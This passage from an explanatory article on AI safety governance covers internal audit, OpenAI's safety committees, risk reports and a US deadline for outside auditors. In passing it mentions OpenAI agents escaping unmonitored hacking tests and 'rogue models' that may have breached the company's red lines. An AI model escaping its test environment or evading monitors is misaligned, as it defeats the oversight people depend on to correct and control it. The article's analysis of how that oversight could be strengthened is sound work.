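The matches in the last column are the author's, not Schuett's. Schuett argues that the model could help a company find risks that nobody covers, manage known risks better and give its board a way to oversee executives. An internal auditor who listed every place where OpenAI ran agents, then asked who was monitoring each one, might have found the unmonitored hacking tests before the agents escaped from them.

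The model allows a company to put its safety teams inside research. The current version, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020, lets a company combine the first and second lines and requires independence from management only for the third. OpenAI's July reorganization could therefore be acceptable under this model, but it makes an independent third line more important, because the people who build the AI models and the people who challenge them now report to the same vice president.

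Doubts about whether OpenAI followed its own rules show why such a check would be useful. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High risk for cybersecurity, and that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards this rating requires. Outsiders had to infer the answer from an accident, but an internal auditor with access to the records could have settled the question.

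Having three lines is not enough by itself. Many banks used the model before and after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had given them a false sense of security. The commission found that risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge the staff who made money. Safety researchers could easily be in the same position at an AI company preparing to sell shares.

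After the *Columbia* disaster, investigators proposed a stronger version of the second line. The space shuttle broke up in February 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had requested pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

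Control over waivers carries more power than a right to give advice. OpenAI had good reasons to run its hacking tests without the usual safeguards, since testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every attack. Under the board's design, though, the staff who wanted the results would have needed permission for the exception from someone who lost nothing if the tests started a month late.

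NASA had one advantage over AI companies, which was that its engineers could specify what condition a wing had to be in before the shuttle flew, so they could tell when someone was asking for an exception. AI developers have few requirements that precise. An independent authority at OpenAI would first have to write some, such as a rule that no agent may run hacking tests without a working monitor.

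### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI relies mainly on two committees to connect its teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the evidence on each frontier model. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees the company's decisions.

| Who | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend what safeguards a model needs and whether they are good enough | OpenAI's leadership |
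| OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he chooses | Approve or reject those recommendations, and decide on a release | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions, and delay or halt a release | No executive; the committee belongs to the board |

The Safety Advisory Group gives specialists on different risks a place to compare results. OpenAI told Obsolete in 2025 that it had put all its safety governance under the group, and that the group's leadership would rotate in one-year terms. Its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson said her job included deciding, based on the evidence, which protections were needed. Rotation can bring in fresh opinions, but a chair who will soon need another job at the company may be reluctant to antagonize colleagues.

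The framework OpenAI published that April did not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot tell how many work for the executives whose models they review. Axios reported that Agarwal left the company in July 2026. Her one-year term had probably ended by then. Even so, OpenAI lost both her and Heidecke that month, and Scandinaro moved to a narrower job. All three had worked across several kinds of risk.

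The group can also only advise. If it recommends against a release and the chief executive disagrees, the release goes ahead unless the board steps in. The group's objection is still useful because it leaves a record that the board can read.

The board's committee has more power. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee's four members can halt the release of a model they consider unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, put this a little more mildly, telling O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases" until the company has taken certain precautions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

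The committee has become more independent, and its legal position has improved. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and several other people who ran parts of the company, so they were partly overseeing themselves. Altman left the committee later that year. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure. The agreements require decisions on safety and security to come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's, though he may attend all of the company board's meetings and see the safety information it receives.

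The committee has a wider remit than any safety team described so far. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers agents, the theft of model weights, weapons and the effects of chatbots on mental health. In principle, the committee can ask why no team below it is responsible for a problem.

But the committee can only ask about problems it hears of. Its four overseers are part-time (Kolter also runs a university department) and cannot read agents' transcripts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, it has to get most of its information from the executives it oversees. Warnings about the message board that never reached the leaders of the July 5 response probably had little chance of reaching the committee in time.

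### Risk reports

A company can also connect its teams by making them write reports together. Under OpenAI's framework, staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews both. This combines several teams' work, but only for one model at a time. It suits questions such as whether Astra could help a criminal break into a bank, but is less suited to studying what happens when hundreds of agents running in tests start to cooperate.

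Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report explains how the models' abilities, the threats Anthropic is worried about and its protections fit together, and how much risk remains overall. Whoever writes it has to combine findings from the interpretability, alignment, safeguards and security teams, and so has a good chance of noticing if the alignment team's argument depends on a monitor that the security team knows to be unreliable.

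Such a report is an easy way to get an overall view, because nobody has to change managers. Its weakness is that the company writes it about itself. The report can miss a problem that no team has noticed, and executives can publish a frank report and then release the model anyway. A report is more useful when someone who doesn't work for those executives checks it and can take the results to the board.

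### The White House deadline

The US government has now asked for part of this structure. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. This is one of the voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September, so missing the deadline would not break the law.

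Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have safety teams, so the first half of the promise should be easy for them to keep. That half could make more difference at SpaceX, whose AI company, xAI, had four safety staff when it last described them.

The auditors are the more important addition, because they could do the work of the third line. How much they achieve will depend on whom they report to. If they report to a company's board and can see its training runs, they could check whether monitors cover every place where agents work. But if the vice president of research hires them, pays them and can replace them, they would have the same difficulty as embedded safety researchers and know less about the models.

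The schedule gives the companies a good deal of freedom at first. They must choose their auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027.
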